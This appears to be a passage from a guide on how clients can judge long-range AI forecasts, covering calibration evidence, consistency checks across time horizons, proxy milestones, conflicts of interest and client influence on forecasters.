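For distant forecasts, these consistency checks may be the only ones a client can make. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecast of AGI's arrival has been resolved, so nobody can measure how well calibrated forecasters are on that question. They add that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-range, precise questions may not be on long-range, vague ones.

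A provider's good record on short-range forecasts might not carry over to long-range ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI (2023)* suggests that people who forecast short-range events learn that things change more slowly than expected. Assuming slow change earns good scores over three months but could be a mistake over twenty years, and forecasters get little chance to correct it because long-range questions take so long to resolve.

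In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so the accurate forecasters did not share a view that a client could adopt. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range, since nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, questions due in 2030 will show whether accuracy over a few years carries over to forecasts five to eight years ahead.

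The best evidence on longer periods comes from forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and which borders would change. On nuclear weapons, specialists had a better average Brier score (0.034) than other forecasters (0.057). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists also clearly beat a baseline that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

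Specialists had no advantage on borders, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the others. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast as they did for nuclear weapons. Expert knowledge can therefore help over 25 years, but only on some subjects, and a client cannot easily tell beforehand which ones.

This is weak evidence for long-range forecasts of AI. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI has changed far more in the past five years than the list of nuclear powers did in 25.

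The study does suggest that a client can usefully ask for the chance of the same event within 5, 10 and 25 years. If the first answer is 10% and the risk is constant, the others should be about 19% and 41%. A provider may have good reasons to expect the risk to change, but it should be able to state them. People often raise their estimates too little as the period grows, although a constant 1% yearly risk compounds to about 63% over a century. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct arithmetic and were also more accurate.

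### Substitutes for a distant outcome

**Intermediate milestones** let a client start scoring long-range forecasts sooner. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event happens, experts saw a 50% chance of it by 2035. Someone who held both views would put the chance by 2035 at 31%. The public's median for 2050 was 35%, which gives about 18% by 2035 if the timing is the same. An event by 2035 would favour the experts' forecast by only about 1.8 to 1, and the absence of one would favour the public's by about 1.2 to 1. A single milestone like this rarely settles much. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) also warns that good short-range proxies for long-range outcomes are hard to find.

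A client can score forecasts on questions with no agreed answer by asking the provider to **predict a later panel's opinion**. LEAP's question about AGI works this way, but the panel might not vote until 2050, so the client could wait as long for the vote as for the event itself. The client could instead ask the provider to predict what the panel will say next year about 2050, but opinions may barely move in that time. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's effect on society by 2040 and repeated the question nine months later, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer on a ten-level scale. A forecaster who knows nothing about 2040 could therefore score well by predicting no change.

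Enough time has passed to check old technology forecasts, but Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many were too vague to judge and others depended on figures that nobody still collects. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of such forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions of AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

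Of the three, milestones are the most useful to a client because they at least concern events in the world. Several milestones with different causes are better than one. The client should still not pay extra for a forecast that distinguishes a 30% from a 40% chance of something in 2050, because no record shows that any provider can tell them apart.

### Who benefits from the forecast

The fewer outcomes a client can check, the more it depends on the provider's good faith. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A client should ask whether AI companies pay the provider, whether the provider or its staff invest in them, and whether anyone bets on the provider's forecasts before clients receive them. A provider that sells AI gains when clients expect rapid progress, and one that sells human judgement gains when they doubt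 AI. Investors can also gain from optimistic forecasts, which can attract money to the companies they describe.

The source used to resolve a forecast question can also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This does not show that OpenAI misused its access, but a forecast question about FrontierMath should require a score measured by someone other than OpenAI.

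A client with enough of a provider's past forecasts can check them for bias, since a financial interest alone does not prove it. If a provider that owns shares in AI companies is well calibrated on other subjects but its AI forecasts are consistently too high, the client has a reason to discount those forecasts.

Clients can also influence a forecast. In December 2023, more than 50 of Good Judgment's superforecasters began discussing the origin of the virus behind Covid-19 for a survey that John Halstead had commissioned. On 8 December they put the chance that people had caught it naturally from animals at 73%, and the chance of a research-related accident at 25%. On 21 December the client sent them questions about their assessments and a reading list with four items for each side. Over the following days, the chance of a natural origin fell to 67%. It then recovered as they discussed genetic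 studies and how often viruses had jumped from animals to people before, reaching 74% by 23 February.

The timing suggests that the client's comments affected the forecast, at least for a while. The comments may have contained useful evidence, or the forecasters may have given too much weight to what the client seemed to find important. Readers can't tell which from the averages, and the true origin may never be certain enough to score the forecast. But Good Judgment published the dates, the figures and the reading list, so readers can see the dip. The headline figure might have been several points lower if the survey had ended at New Year.

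A client who wants to comment should therefore have the provider record a forecast first, and keep both the original and the revised version. Comments should go to all the forecasters in writing, without hinting at the answer the client prefers. Suppose the insurer's finance director, who wants the long contract, sends the provider several articles about companies that have been slow to adopt AI. The forecasters then lower their estimate of the chance of a cheaper offer from 40% to 33%, and the reopening clause no longer seems worth its price. With both forecasts and the articles on file, the board can ask which fact changed the forecasters' minds before it decides to do without the clause.
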